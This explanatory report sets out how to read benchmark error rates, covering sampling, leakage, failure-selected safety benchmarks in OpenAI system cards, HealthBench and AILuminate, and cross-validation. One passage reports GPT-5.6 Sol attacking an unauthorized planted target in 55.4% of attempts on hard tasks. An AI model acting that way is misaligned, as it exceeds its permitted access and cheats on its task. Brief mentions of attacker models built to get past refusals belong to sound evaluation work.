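# Unbiased error estimation for benchmarks built from known model failures

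## What a benchmark error rate estimates

A benchmark is a set of test questions together with a method for scoring the answers. Researchers use benchmarks to compare AI models and track progress, and they usually report one number per model, such as the share of questions it got wrong. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) add that a dataset and a metric become a benchmark when a research community adopts them as a shared framework for comparing methods. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) note that benchmarks also help determine which general-purpose models the EU's AI Act treats as carrying systemic risk.

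A benchmark's error rate can mislead even when every answer is scored correctly. Builders sometimes keep or write questions because an earlier model failed them, and a benchmark's questions sometimes end up in the training data of later models. The error rate still measures something in these cases, but working out what requires a few definitions from statistics.

### Items, draws and error rates

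An item is one test question or prompt together with the rule for scoring the answer. Language models usually produce text by random sampling, so the same model can get an item right on one attempt and wrong on the next. A draw is one sampled response. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from an international network of government evaluators, calls the question alone a "test item" and a draw a "trial".

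In the simplest case, a draw scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the model's benchmark score is the average. The error rate is the share of draws that are wrong, or one minus the score. For a given model, each item has an error probability, which is the share of draws that would be wrong if the evaluator kept sampling forever. The item pool is the full set of candidate items before anyone discards any, or the population those items represent. The target error rate is the error rate the evaluator wants to know for a stated model on a stated pool.

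Bias and variance describe how an estimate would behave if an evaluator repeated the whole exercise many times, with a new choice of items and new draws each time. Bias is the gap between the average of her estimates and the target error rate, and an estimate is unbiased if that gap is zero. Variance measures how widely the estimates scatter around their own average. Its square root, the standard error, gives the typical size of the scatter in percentage points.

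Suppose a model's target error rate is 20%. One evaluator picks 50 items at random from the pool and takes one draw on each. Her estimate is unbiased, but its standard error is 5.7 points, so a single run could easily give 14% or 26%. Her colleague collects 5,000 items from a website with easier questions, on which the model's error rate is 12%. His standard error is below half a point, so his estimate is consistently close to 12%, about eight points too low. Although he uses a hundred times as many items, his estimate will usually be further from the target rate than hers. The expected squared error of an estimate is its variance plus the square of its bias, and collecting more items of the same kind reduces only the variance.

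### Three readings of one score

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, begins with a model that answered 430 of 500 questions correctly. This 14% error rate could describe at least three things.

The narrowest quantity a benchmark can estimate is the error rate on these exact 500 items, which is the average of the model's error probabilities over them. The only randomness comes from sampling the model's answers. If the evaluator also treats each recorded score as fixed and scores only some of the items to save money, the error comes from the choice of subset. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) calculates this error for a random subset by multiplying the spread of scores across items by the square root of (N − k)/[k(N − 1)], where N is the number of items in the full set and k the number in the subset. This factor is about 0.095 for 100 items out of 1,000, and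 zero for all 1,000.

Most readers of a benchmark score want the pool error rate, the average error probability over all the items that could have been on the test, rather than the error rate on those particular 500 questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, formalizes this by assuming that the items were sampled at random from an unseen, infinite population of questions. The variance of the score then has two parts, one from the choice of items, since some are harder than others, and one from the randomness of the draws on each item. With n items and K draws on each, the variance is (A + B/K)/n, where A is the variance of the error probability across the pool and B is the average variance of a single draw on a given item. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls the two parts data noise and prediction noise, and points out that rerunning a model on the same questions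 can reveal only the prediction noise.

Miller works through a case in which error probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that A is 1/12 and B is 1/6. For a benchmark of 500 items the formula gives these standard errors, in percentage points:

| Draws per item | Error rate on these 500 items | Pool error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| No limit | 0 | 1.3 |

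Repeated sampling can estimate the error rate on the 500 items to any precision, but the uncertainty about the pool's error rate can't fall below 1.3 points without more items. The items also have to be independent. MGSM, a mathematics benchmark, has 2,500 items, but they are 250 questions, each in several languages. When Miller accounted for this grouping, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, the standard error tripled.

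The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has since made the same distinction in official guidance. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish benchmark accuracy (performance on a fixed benchmark) from generalized accuracy (performance on all potential items similar to those in the benchmark). They evaluated 22 language models on three benchmarks. According to the accompanying announcement, NIST's *New Report*, some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy on a set of science questions but not in generalized accuracy. In those pairs, one model was better on the questions in the set, but there was not enough evidence to tell whether it was better on questions of that kind. The usual textbook interval was valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy.

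The same analysis shows that tasks with similar average scores can have different sources of variation. Models scored roughly 83% both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether arguments are logically valid. On the table problems, their results tended to differ between questions but stay consistent when the same question was repeated, whereas a larger part of the variation on the logic problems came from the same model answering the same question differently.

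In the third reading, a benchmark error rate estimates the average error of a training procedure, rather than a finished model, over the different training sets and random seeds it might have had. A developer choosing between two ways of training wants to know this average for each. Suppose one procedure, run three times, yields models with pool error rates of 14%, 18% and 22%. The error rate of a run picked at random is an unbiased but fairly noisy estimate of the 18% average. If the developer releases the best run, 14% is correct for the released model but too low for the procedure. Comparisons between procedures were part of machine learning's early development. Raji and colleagues trace benchmarks back to contests in which competitors received common training data and a referee scored the prediction rules they submitted. This reading is also the closest to k-fold and leave-one-out validation,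 which train several models on different parts of the data and average their errors.

### Right for the items, wrong for the pool

A measured error rate can be an unbiased estimate for the benchmark's own items but far from the error rate for the pool they came from. For example, in a pool of 1,000 items, a model might have an error probability of 10% on each of 900 items and 60% on each of the other 100, which makes the pool error rate 15%. If a builder publishes only the 100 hard items, an evaluator who takes ten new draws on each will get a result near 60%, with a standard error of 1.5 points.

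The estimate is unbiased and fairly precise for those 100 items, but it is 45 points too high as an estimate of the pool error rate. More draws or a better standard error formula won't reveal this. Miller's formula for the pool gives the same standard error of 1.5 points, because it assumes the items were chosen at random and these 100 hardly differ from one another.

NIST's definition does not solve the problem either, because it refers to items similar to those in the benchmark, and items similar to these 100 are other hard items. An interval for generalized accuracy can be correct for that population and still be far from 15%. For a filtered benchmark, it therefore matters whether "the pool" means the candidates before the filter or the items that would pass it. In this report, it means the candidates before the filter unless the text names another pool.

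### How benchmark papers choose and label their items

A benchmark's error rate could be read as an estimate of the error rate on a wider pool of tasks if builders sampled at random from that pool, but few do. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences up to 2024. Of these papers, 17.1% used random sampling from a defined space of tasks at least in part, and 7.0% used it as their only method. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

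Convenience sampling, which means using whatever data is at hand, was more common, but the review gives inconsistent figures for it. One passage gives 27.0% of benchmarks, while another gives 12.3% that used nothing else and a further 27.0% that used it in part. Bean and colleagues illustrate the harm with AIME, a mathematics exam taken without calculators. Its problems use numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's error rate on AIME is a poor guide to its error rate on the same kind of problem with larger numbers.

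The review also found that 46.2% of benchmarks selected at least some items from a larger set by a stated rule. One such rule would be "keep the questions that this model got wrong", although the review does not count how many benchmarks used it. The percentages are uncertain because reviewers who coded the same paper had moderate agreement, and the search left out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. But random sampling is so far from the norm that recoding the papers would hardly change the overall finding.

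Even a perfect random sample from the pool of questions would not by itself justify reading a benchmark's error rate as a fact about reasoning, bias or safety. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and checked whether benchmarks for the same concept ranked the models in a similar order. For safety concepts, the agreement was often weak. Model rankings by accuracy on BBQ, a widely reported test of social bias, were more like those from reasoning benchmarks than those from other bias benchmarks.

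Desai and colleagues acknowledge that two benchmarks may define bias differently and each measure its own version well, so weak agreement does not prove that any of these tests is bad. Because their study compares rankings, it also cannot establish whether a given error rate is too high or too low. It does show that a label such as "bias" is too loose to identify a pool. To say which error rate a score estimates, one has to describe the items and how the builder obtained them.

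### From test to model, and from model to test

Random sampling also requires that the model and the test have not influenced each other, but information can pass from either one to the other.

Leakage occurs when test items, or information about them, reach a model before anyone scores it. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) compares this to a student who sits an exam after receiving all the questions. Suppose a model's error rate on a pool is 30%, and a builder draws 500 items from it at random. If 200 of them leak into training and the model's error probability on those falls to 5%, its error rate on the benchmark will be about 20%. That figure is accurate for those 500 items, but the model still fails close to 30% of the time on the rest of the pool, assuming that what it memorized does not carry over. One defence is to keep test items secret, and NIST has launched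 a programme that evaluates models on blind datasets, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

A failure-selected benchmark is one whose items a builder kept or wrote because a particular model, called the screening model, failed them. Such tests are useful because questions that every model answers correctly cannot distinguish between models. Bean and colleagues' checklist recommends both items that probe known weaknesses of language models and items that represent the whole task space. A builder can include both, but the plain average error rate over the mixture will generally overstate how often models fail on the pool.

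Leakage tends to push the measured error rate below the pool error rate, and selection by failure tends to push it above. Both can affect the same benchmark if a builder selects items that one model failed and a later model trains on the published benchmark. There is no reason to expect the two distortions to cancel.

Evaluators can score a model on a holdout, a set of items kept away from training and tuning. They can also use k-fold or leave-one-out validation, or correct a score for the way the builder chose the items. Whether each estimator is unbiased depends on which error rate it is meant to estimate and on whether information has flowed from the test to the model or from the model to the test.

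## How safety benchmarks are constructed

A safety benchmark measures how often a model does something harmful, such as helping with a crime or inventing a medical fact. Before any model is scored, the benchmark's builders decide which prompts to include, and this determines which pool of prompts the error rate can describe. They also decide what counts as an error.

| Decision | Does it change which prompts are included? |
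|---|---|
| Listing behaviours or hazards | Yes. Nothing off the list can appear |
| Collecting prompts | Yes. Each source covers a different pool |
| Screening prompts against existing models | Yes. Prompts that models handle well drop out |
| Writing reference answers or grader instructions | No |
| Checking labels | Only if the builder discards disputed items |
| Splitting public from hidden items | Not overall, but a non-random split gives the two parts different contents |
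| Setting the score and pass mark | No |
| Replacing items when scores saturate | Yes, usually towards harder prompts |

Much of the public evidence about these decisions comes from system cards, in which developers report the safety tests they ran on a new model.

### From a list of hazards to a set of prompts

An item's inclusion probability is the chance that it ends up in the benchmark. If the builder leaves a behaviour off the list of what to test, every item that would test it has an inclusion probability of zero. The disallowed-content tests in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) cover eight categories, including self-harm, hate and gore. OpenAI first published tests dedicated to users under 18 in an August 2026 update. Until then, readers could learn little from its published scores about whether a model followed the stricter rules for teenagers.

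Lists mostly reflect faults that someone has already noticed. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a way to find others in ChatGPT's logs. Language models look for past conversations in which the user's mood worsened, then judge whether something ChatGPT did might explain it. These conversations were about twice as likely to contain a breach of OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour. One user had waited hours for work that ChatGPT had promised to do in the background but couldn't. Another lost data after running a macro that deleted entire rows. Because the search begins with unhappy users, it will tend to miss harmful answers that leave the user satisfied.

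Once benchmark builders have a list, they can ask experts to write prompts, take them from logs of real use, reuse transcripts from red-teamers (people who try to provoke failures), or have a model generate them.

Benchmarks written by experts contain only the questions those experts think of. For one laboratory test in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), scientists wrote up 52 procedures they had used themselves, then wrote three questions about each. As with MGSM's translated questions, the resulting 156 questions are not independent.

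Randomly sampled logs come closest to the pool that most readers have in mind. For another test in the same card, OpenAI sampled uniformly from ChatGPT conversations, but excluded users who do not allow this use of their data and conversations that involve more than text. The sample therefore represents a somewhat narrower pool than all of ChatGPT's traffic. A set of conversations chosen for their difficulty also comes from production data, but it does not represent that pool.

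Red-team transcripts and generated attacks cover what attackers try, and builders often keep the attempts that succeeded. For OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), attacker models instructed to get past the refusals of earlier GPT models generated the fixed set of adversarial prompts. Generated prompts take little effort to produce, but many of them may be variations on one idea, which causes the same grouping problem as the three questions per procedure.

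Some prompts are generated during the test. In OpenAI's mental-health tests, a simulated user responds to whatever the model has just written, so two models that start from the same opening soon face different conversations. This can expose faults that only emerge over a long exchange, but part of the difference between two models' scores then comes from the different messages they received.

A benchmark made up entirely of harmful requests would give a perfect score to a model that refuses everything, so builders sometimes add harmless prompts. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risk, includes benign, dual-use and high-risk prompts in its BioTIER test. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of the high-risk prompts and responded correctly to 99% of the safe ones, which gives error rates of 34% and 1%. An average over equal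 numbers of both would be 17.5%, while an average over nine safe prompts for every high-risk one would be 4.3%. Each average is correct only for its own mixture, so it is more useful to report the two rates separately.

### Screening against existing models

A benchmark is failure-selected if its builder keeps only the prompts that existing models fail. The same selection can happen without a separate filtering step. User complaints, successful attacks and logged incidents were recorded because a model did badly. Question writers can also select for failure by testing each draft question on a model, as in TruthfulQA and Humanity's Last Exam.

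Screening can be partial. To test how well AI judges detect misbehaviour, Sheahan combined production conversations with red-team material and gave problem behaviours more weight than they have in real use. An average over such a set overstates how common the problems are. A builder who knows the weights can correct the average, but not if prompts that models handled well had no chance of inclusion.

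Builders may also choose tasks for something other than the failure they want to measure. OpenAI took the hardest problems from a cybersecurity benchmark and planted an unauthorized target nearby, to see whether a model that couldn't solve the assigned problem would attack the target instead. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 55.4% of attempts at its highest reasoning setting, with production safeguards off. Choosing tasks for their difficulty probably raised the rate of cheating, because a model that is stuck has more reason to cheat. The 55.4% is an estimate for very hard tasks with a tempting shortcut, and OpenAI warns against applying it to normal use.

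### Scoring rules and labels

The builder must also write reference answers, or instructions for a grader, which is often another language model. These can change the error rate a great deal, although they do not affect which prompts are selected.

OpenAI scores factual accuracy by both the percentage of claims that contain an error and the percentage of responses with at least one error. If every response contains 20 claims and one of them is wrong, the first error rate is 5% and the second is 100%.

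How refusals are scored can matter just as much. One of OpenAI's biology tests has 60 multiple-choice questions and a pass mark of 80%, which is the score from choosing the experts' most common answer to each question. GPT-6 Astra scored 63.3% when OpenAI counted refusals as wrong and 90.0% when it counted them as right, a difference of 16 questions. The lower score is closer to what a user would get from the model. The higher score is a cautious upper bound on what the model knows, because it may well know the answers it declines to give.

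Builders check automatic graders by having people judge some of the same responses. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that human reviewers agreed with the grader on 75% of factual claims. OpenAI staff examined the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to find more real errors than the reviewers did. That is reassuring about missed errors, but false alarms can greatly inflate the measured error rate when real errors are rare. Suppose 2% of a model's claims are false, and a grader catches all of them but also flags 3% of the true claims. The measured error rate is then 4.9%, more than double the actual rate.

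Label checking changes which items are in the benchmark if the builder drops those that reviewers disagree on. Disputed items are often difficult or ambiguous, so removing them can lower the error rate while making the remaining labels more trustworthy. The cleaned set then represents the clear cases in the pool.

### Hidden items, pass marks and retirement

Builders who keep some items secret to guard against leakage can choose them at random. The public and hidden items then represent the same pool, so a model's error rates on the two should differ only by chance. Splitting by source instead tests whether a model's resistance carries over to an unfamiliar attacker, which a random split of one attacker's prompts cannot show. In the adversarial test for GPT-6 Astra, for example, half of the prompts came from an attacker that had played no part in generating training data.

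Pass marks turn an error rate into a decision. In May 2026, OpenAI compared its models' scores on a set of 350 virology questions with an expert baseline of 22.1%. In July, it changed the baseline to 31%, a rounded estimate of the 80th-percentile expert's score. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 55.5%, above both. An expert baseline partly accounts for an unusual choice of items, because experts and models answer the same questions. It no longer does so if the builder screened the items against models but not experts, because the screening then lowers only the models' scores.

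A benchmark saturates when the best models score close to the maximum, which leaves little room to measure further progress. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI stopped reporting two tests of malicious instructions hidden in tool outputs, because recent models had saturated them. It also advises using a newer health benchmark, HealthBench Professional, because it believes differences between leading models on the original HealthBench are approaching the level of noise. When a harder set replaces a saturated one, scores fall even if no model has become worse, so error rates on the two sets are not directly comparable.

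### OpenAI's Production Benchmarks

OpenAI replaced its main test of disallowed content in this way. Recent models handled the requests in its older Standard evaluation almost perfectly, and by GPT-5 the evaluation no longer gave useful information about small changes in safety. OpenAI had introduced the Production Benchmarks alongside it shortly before GPT-5, when it released ChatGPT agent. Both sets covered several languages, but the new one consisted mostly of conversations with several rounds of prompt and response.

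OpenAI's description of the set has become more explicit. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI described the conversations as "representative of production data", though it added that the set was designed to be challenging. In the GPT-5.5 Instant card of May 2026, it described them as representative of "challenging examples from production data", built around cases in which existing models "were not yet giving ideal responses". It also warned that the error rates do not represent average production traffic. Someone who read only the first description might have taken the failure rate for an estimate of how often ChatGPT fails in ordinary use.

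The published metric, called "not_unsafe", is the share of items on which the model did not produce disallowed output. Subtracting it from one gives these failure rates for six of the eight categories:

| Category | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant | Significant change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonviolent illicit behaviour | 7.3% | 4.3% | No |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 5.7% | No |
| Hate | 9.6% | 17.3% | No |
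| Self-harm | 11.6% | 12.2% | No |
| Gore | 13.3% | 29.7% | Yes |
| Sexual content | 14.3% | 19.4% | Yes |

The 29.7% for gore is an estimate of how often GPT-5.5 Instant fails on conversations like these, which earlier models had handled poorly. OpenAI runs the test without the filters and other safeguards in its products, such as ChatGPT's additional safeguard intended to stop graphic sexual material from reaching users. The table therefore can't be used to calculate how often the whole product fails on typical conversations.

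OpenAI used an exact paired McNemar test to decide which changes were significant. The test compares two models on the same items and ignores items that both pass or both fail. Suppose the new model fails b items that the old one passed, and passes c items that the old one failed. If the two models were equally likely to fail overall, each of these b + c items would be equally likely to go either way, like a fair coin toss. The test calculates the probability that b + c fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as the observed results.

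The card does not give the number of items per category, but the scores help narrow it down. All eleven extremism scores in the May and July 2026 cards fit a set of 53 items with one response each, and no smaller number fits. On 53 items, GPT-5.5 Instant's score of 0.943 means three failures. GPT-5.3 Instant had none, so b is 3 and c is 0. If each of the three differences were equally likely to favor either model, all three would favor the same model a quarter of the time, so the rise from 0% to 5.7% is weak evidence of a change. With 106 items, the same scores would mean six failures, and the probability would be about 3%, below the usual 5% threshold for significance. OpenAI's table does not mark the change as significant, which also suggests 53 items rather than 106.

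Statistical significance does not depend only on the size of the change. Failures rose by 7.7 points on hate, which was not significant, and by 5.1 points on sexual content, which was. The sexual-content category may have more items, or fewer of its changes may have cancelled out. The significant result may also be a false alarm, since independent tests at the 5% level could produce at least one up to about a third of the time even if nothing had changed in any of the eight categories.

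Pairing removes the noise that would arise if each model faced different items, but it does not correct for how OpenAI chose them. A significant result is evidence of a difference on conversations of this kind. The choice of items may even have favoured the newer model, GPT-5.5 Instant, if poor responses from GPT-5.3 Instant or a close relative helped shape the set. That bias would make the newer model look better, so it cannot explain why that model's failures on gore more than doubled.

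The July card has the same eight categories and the same warning about average traffic. It reports failure rates on gore of 29.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 41.5% for the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna, against 20.0% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. Because policies, graders and datasets change over time, OpenAI advises readers to generally compare only scores in the same table. In September, with GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI renamed the metric "safe completion rate" and extended it to the model's actions as well as its text, so a model can fail by doing something disallowed with a tool even if its reply is acceptable. OpenAI also reported how often its models refuse legitimate requests, which the original metric does not measure.

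### Factual errors that users flagged

The GPT-5.5 Instant card reports tests for false statements on three sets of prompts. The first represents ChatGPT conversations that involve many facts, and the second consists of difficult medical, legal and financial questions. The third contains conversations in which users of earlier models flagged a factual error. Identifying details were removed from these conversations.

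A conversation enters the user-flagged set only if an earlier model wrote something that looked false to the user and the user reported it. The set will therefore overrepresent errors that are easy to spot. Suppose half of a model's errors are obvious and users flag one in 100 of them, while the other half are subtle and users flag only one in 10,000. About 99% of the flagged errors will be obvious. A new model that avoids every obvious error but makes all the subtle ones would look almost perfect on the set, even though it still makes half as many errors as the earlier model.

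Since July, OpenAI has reported two measures on this set. One is the share of responses that contain any factual error, which estimates how accurate the model is on conversations that were difficult for earlier models. The other is the share of responses that repeat the error the user flagged. GPT-5.6 Sol had a slightly lower share of responses with any error than GPT-5.5, and a significantly lower share that repeated the flagged error. A model can stop repeating old mistakes without becoming much more accurate overall, because it may make a new mistake on the same question.

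OpenAI writes in the GPT-6 Astra card that it expects error rates on this set to be "much higher" than in normal use. It does not present either figure as a production rate.

### The fairness score that OpenAI divides by ten

For its fairness test, OpenAI instead tries to convert the result on selected prompts into an estimate for normal traffic. A user gives a name that is statistically more common among men or among women, then makes a request, such as asking for a fairytale. OpenAI uses GPT-4o to check for harmful stereotypes in how the responses differ. The set has over 600 prompts on which an earlier model, GPT-4o-mini, showed high rates of bias, and OpenAI describes them as an order of magnitude more difficult than standard production traffic. OpenAI divides the result by ten and reports it as "harm_overall", the expected difference in biased answers between male and female names.

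GPT-5.5 Instant scored 0.0101, so its result on the prompts themselves, before division, was about 0.101. GPT-5.3 Instant scored 0.0072. The division doesn't affect this comparison because it shrinks both scores and their confidence intervals by the same factor, and the intervals overlap either way. But the divisor matters a great deal for estimating how much bias occurs in ordinary use.

Dividing by ten is correct only if the scored model shows ten times as much bias on these prompts as on ordinary traffic. That may have been true of GPT-4o-mini, but the ratio can differ for another model. For example, GPT-4o-mini might give biased answers to 10% of the selected prompts and 1% of ordinary ones. A later model that improved mainly on requests for stories, which make up much of the selected set, might have rates of 2% and 0.5%. Its ratio would be four, so dividing by ten would put its rate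 in ordinary use at 0.2%, less than half the true figure.

The research behind the test gives further reason to doubt a constant ratio. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) took the first messages of real chats and generated responses to them under different user names. The grader compared pairs of responses, and the researchers subtracted the rate of reverse stereotypes to cancel out random variation. On random English prompts, harmful gender stereotypes appeared in fewer than 0.1% of pairs for every model studied. Story-writing requests produced the most bias. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, averaged above 2% on these requests, at least twenty times its overall rate. All the other models stayed below 1% on every task.

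If the card's score were the same kind of rate that Eloundou and colleagues measured, GPT-5.5 Instant's 0.0101 after the division would mean 1.01%, more than ten times the ceiling they found for earlier models on random prompts. The two measures may well differ, since the form of the conversations is different and the grading may be too, so the comparison does not prove that the divisor is wrong. But it is a reason not to read 1% as the share of ordinary ChatGPT answers that contain a harmful stereotype.

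To justify the divisor, OpenAI could run several models on both the selected prompts and a random sample of traffic, using the same grader, and publish each model's ratio between the two failure rates. If the ratios were all close to ten, dividing a new model's score by ten would be reasonable, though still an extrapolation. The check would need a lot of data, because at a rate of 0.1%, 10,000 random prompts would yield only about ten failures, and the standard error would be roughly a third of the rate.

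### HealthBench Hard and AILuminate

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, contains 5,000 conversations about health. Physicians wrote criteria for each conversation, with points for what a good response should include and deductions for what it should avoid. A grader model checks each response against these criteria. HealthBench Hard is a subset of 1,000 conversations that were difficult for the leading models of the time. The full set is also public, so anyone can see the effect of this selection by comparing a model's scores on the two sets.

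GPT-5.5 Instant scored 51.4 out of 100 on the full set and 22.9 on the hard subset. GPT-6 Astra scored 58.3 and 36.6. Using the hard-subset score to estimate performance on the full set would give a number more than 20 points too low for each model. The full set isn't a random sample of the health questions people ask, so this comparison shows only the effect of the last selection step, choosing the hard subset.

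HealthBench also shows how much a scoring rule can matter. Long answers can collect more points because they have more chances to meet the criteria, so OpenAI now deducts points for length. On HealthBench Hard, it deducts 3.92 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, and answers under 2,000 characters gain points at the same rate. This adjustment lowered GPT-5.1's score from 41.4 to 25.4 and raised GPT-5.6 Sol's from 31.1 to 33.1, reversing their order although the responses were the same.

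AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, starts from a list of hazards instead of a record of failures. The first version has twelve hazard categories, including violent crime, hate, privacy and suicide. MLCommons published 12,000 practice prompts for developers and kept another 12,000 hidden for official grading. An AI system's overall failure rate depends on how many prompts each hazard receives. The benchmark's designers choose that mixture, and real users might ask about some of these subjects far more often than others.

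Most AILuminate grades are relative. MLCommons compares a system's rate of unsafe responses with that of a reference built from openly available models, and grades the system "Good" if its rate is 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference rate. Only the top grade, "Excellent", uses a fixed threshold, which is less than 0.1% unsafe responses. Relative grades somewhat reduce the effect of an arbitrary choice of prompts, since harder prompts raise both rates. But the ratio stays the same on a different set of prompts only if the change in difficulty multiplies both rates by the same factor. OpenAI's fairness divisor relies on the same assumption.

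### Why builders select for failure

Selecting for failure greatly reduces the number of responses an evaluator has to grade. From a simulation based on ordinary conversations, OpenAI estimated that about 8.6 in every 100,000 turns with GPT-5.6 Sol would break its harassment policy. At that rate, an evaluator would have to grade about 580,000 randomly sampled turns to collect 50 failures. On a set where the model fails 20% of the time, 250 items would be enough. A researcher who wants to understand why a model fails has to read the responses, which is feasible for 250 but not for 580,000.

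It also leaves headroom for scores to improve. A third version of HealthBench, Consensus, uses only criteria that several physicians agreed on. All eight OpenAI models in the July card scored between 94.4 and 96.3 on it, so it barely separates them, while their scores on HealthBench Hard ranged from 25.4 to 34.7. But the headroom doesn't last. Parts of the Production Benchmarks are already close to saturation, and both GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna scored 1.000 on hate.

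Developers also need to know whether they have repaired known faults, and the failed items are the right ones to test for this. Software engineers similarly keep a test for every bug they fix. The aim is to estimate the error rate on the listed items only, and new responses to them do this without bias. The result can still be misread if the developer trained on the items, because the model may have learned the answers without losing the underlying fault.

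A set of old failures is less suitable for measuring how much safer a new model is than its predecessors. GPT-6 Astra refused far more of the adversarial prompts in its system card than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did. OpenAI notes that lower refusal rates were expected for the older models because the attackers had designed the prompts to defeat earlier models. Part of Astra's lead may therefore come from the choice of prompts. Using a held-out attacker for half of the prompts tests whether Astra's resistance extends beyond the attacks in its training, but it does not make the comparison with the older models fair. A fair comparison would require prompts aimed at none of the models or equally at all of them.

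## How holdout, k-fold and leave-one-out validation work

A model usually makes fewer errors on items it trained on than on the rest of the pool. *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection* (2009) traces this observation to work in psychology in the early 1930s. Holdout, k-fold and leave-one-out validation therefore train the model on some items and score it on others. Statisticians developed these methods for models that take little computation to train, often on a few hundred examples. Items serve as both training examples and test questions. For a classifier that flags harmful prompts, for example, an item is a prompt with its correct label.

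### Holdout validation

A developer who has n items and a training procedure takes three steps:

1. Choose h of the items at random and set them aside.
2. Train a model on the other n − h items.
3. Score the model on the h items and average the results.

If eᵢ is 1 when the model gets item i wrong and 0 when it gets it right, the estimate is the sum of eᵢ over the held-out items, divided by h.

Suppose the trained model would fail on 12% of the pool. The held-out items are a random sample from that pool and were not used in training, so the model has a 12% chance of failing each one, and its expected error rate on the holdout is also 12%. The holdout error rate is therefore an unbiased estimate of that model's error rate on the pool, even if the training items came from somewhere else.

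Developers often retrain on all n items after estimating the error, since more data usually helps, and release that model instead. The estimate still describes the model trained on n − h items, which is usually somewhat worse than the released one. Estimates from small holdouts are also noisy.

### K-fold and leave-one-out validation

K-fold validation uses every item for both training and scoring:

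1. Divide the n items at random into k equal parts, or folds.
2. For each fold, train a new model on the other k − 1 folds and score it on the fold left out.
3. Average the k error rates.

The k-fold estimate is (E₁ + … + Eₖ)/k, where Eⱼ is the error rate on fold j of the model trained on the other k − 1 folds. Leave-one-out validation is the case where k equals n. The developer trains n models, each on all the items but one, and scores each model on the item left out of its training. The estimate is (e₁ + … + eₙ)/n, where eᵢ is now the error on item i of the model trained on the other n − 1 items.

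Each fold acts as a holdout for the model that did not train on it, so each Eⱼ is unbiased for that model. Their average is an unbiased estimate of the average failure rate of models the procedure trains on n(1 − 1/k) items, or n − 1 items for leave-one-out validation. Tsamardinos, Greasidou and colleagues (2017) point out in *Bootstrapping the Out-of-sample Predictions for Efficient and Accurate Cross-Validation* that newcomers often wonder which of the k models to use afterwards. None of them is used, because the procedure trains the final model on all the data.

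To see how much the missing items matter, suppose a procedure's average error rate after training on n items is 0.10 + 20/n. With 100 items, the final model has an average error rate of 30%. The estimates average slightly more:

| Method | Models trained | Items per model | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holdout of 20 items | 1 | 80 | 35.0% |
| 5-fold | 5 | 80 | 35.0% |
| 10-fold | 10 | 90 | 32.2% |
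| Leave-one-out | 100 | 99 | 30.2% |

For any learning curve of the form a + c/n, the k-fold estimate is too high by c/[n(k − 1)] on average. Burn (2025), in *Evaluation and Optimization of Leave-one-out Cross-validation for the Lasso*, restates Prabir Burman's finding of a bias of this form in large samples under suitable conditions. The bias is not always upward, because some methods do not reliably improve with more data. The 2009 survey gives the example of copying the label of the single most similar training item.

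Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2024), in *Is Cross-Validation the Gold Standard to Evaluate Model Performance?*, asked whether a developer could do just as well by scoring the final model on its own training items. This underestimates the error, while k-fold overestimates it. They proved that, for a wide range of methods, the k-fold bias in big samples is at least as large as the bias from scoring on the training items, up to a constant factor. The proof assumes that removing one item barely changes the model and that the measure of error is smooth, and right-or-wrong scoring does not obviously meet the second condition. In one of their examples, where the method predicts by averaging the most similar training cases, scoring on the training items gave valid confidence intervals only if the number of cases in each average grew faster than the square root of n. The shortcut is unsafe for language models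 because a model that can memorize single items can have an error rate of zero on its training items whatever its error rate on the pool.

### What the results assume

Holdout validation requires only the held-out items to be independent random draws from the target pool. K-fold and leave-one-out validation require this of every item, because every item is used for testing. If a benchmark contains only items that a screening model failed, k-fold validation estimates the error rate on items that model would fail. Estimating the rate for the original pool requires weights based on inclusion probabilities.

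Each model must also train without any influence from its held-out fold. This applies to every step that uses the items, including choosing input features, wording a prompt and setting the cut-off above which a classifier raises an alarm. Suppose a developer uses all n labels to pick the ten most predictive of 5,000 features, and only then divides the items into folds. The held-out labels have then influenced every model, so the estimated error can be very low even if the labels were random. Repeating the feature selection within each training part avoids this.

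### The average model and the model in hand

A developer about to release a model wants to know that model's error rate. K-fold validation estimates a slightly different number, the average error rate of the models she would get from all the training sets she might have collected. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2022), in *Cross-validation*, proved this for linear regression fitted by least squares.

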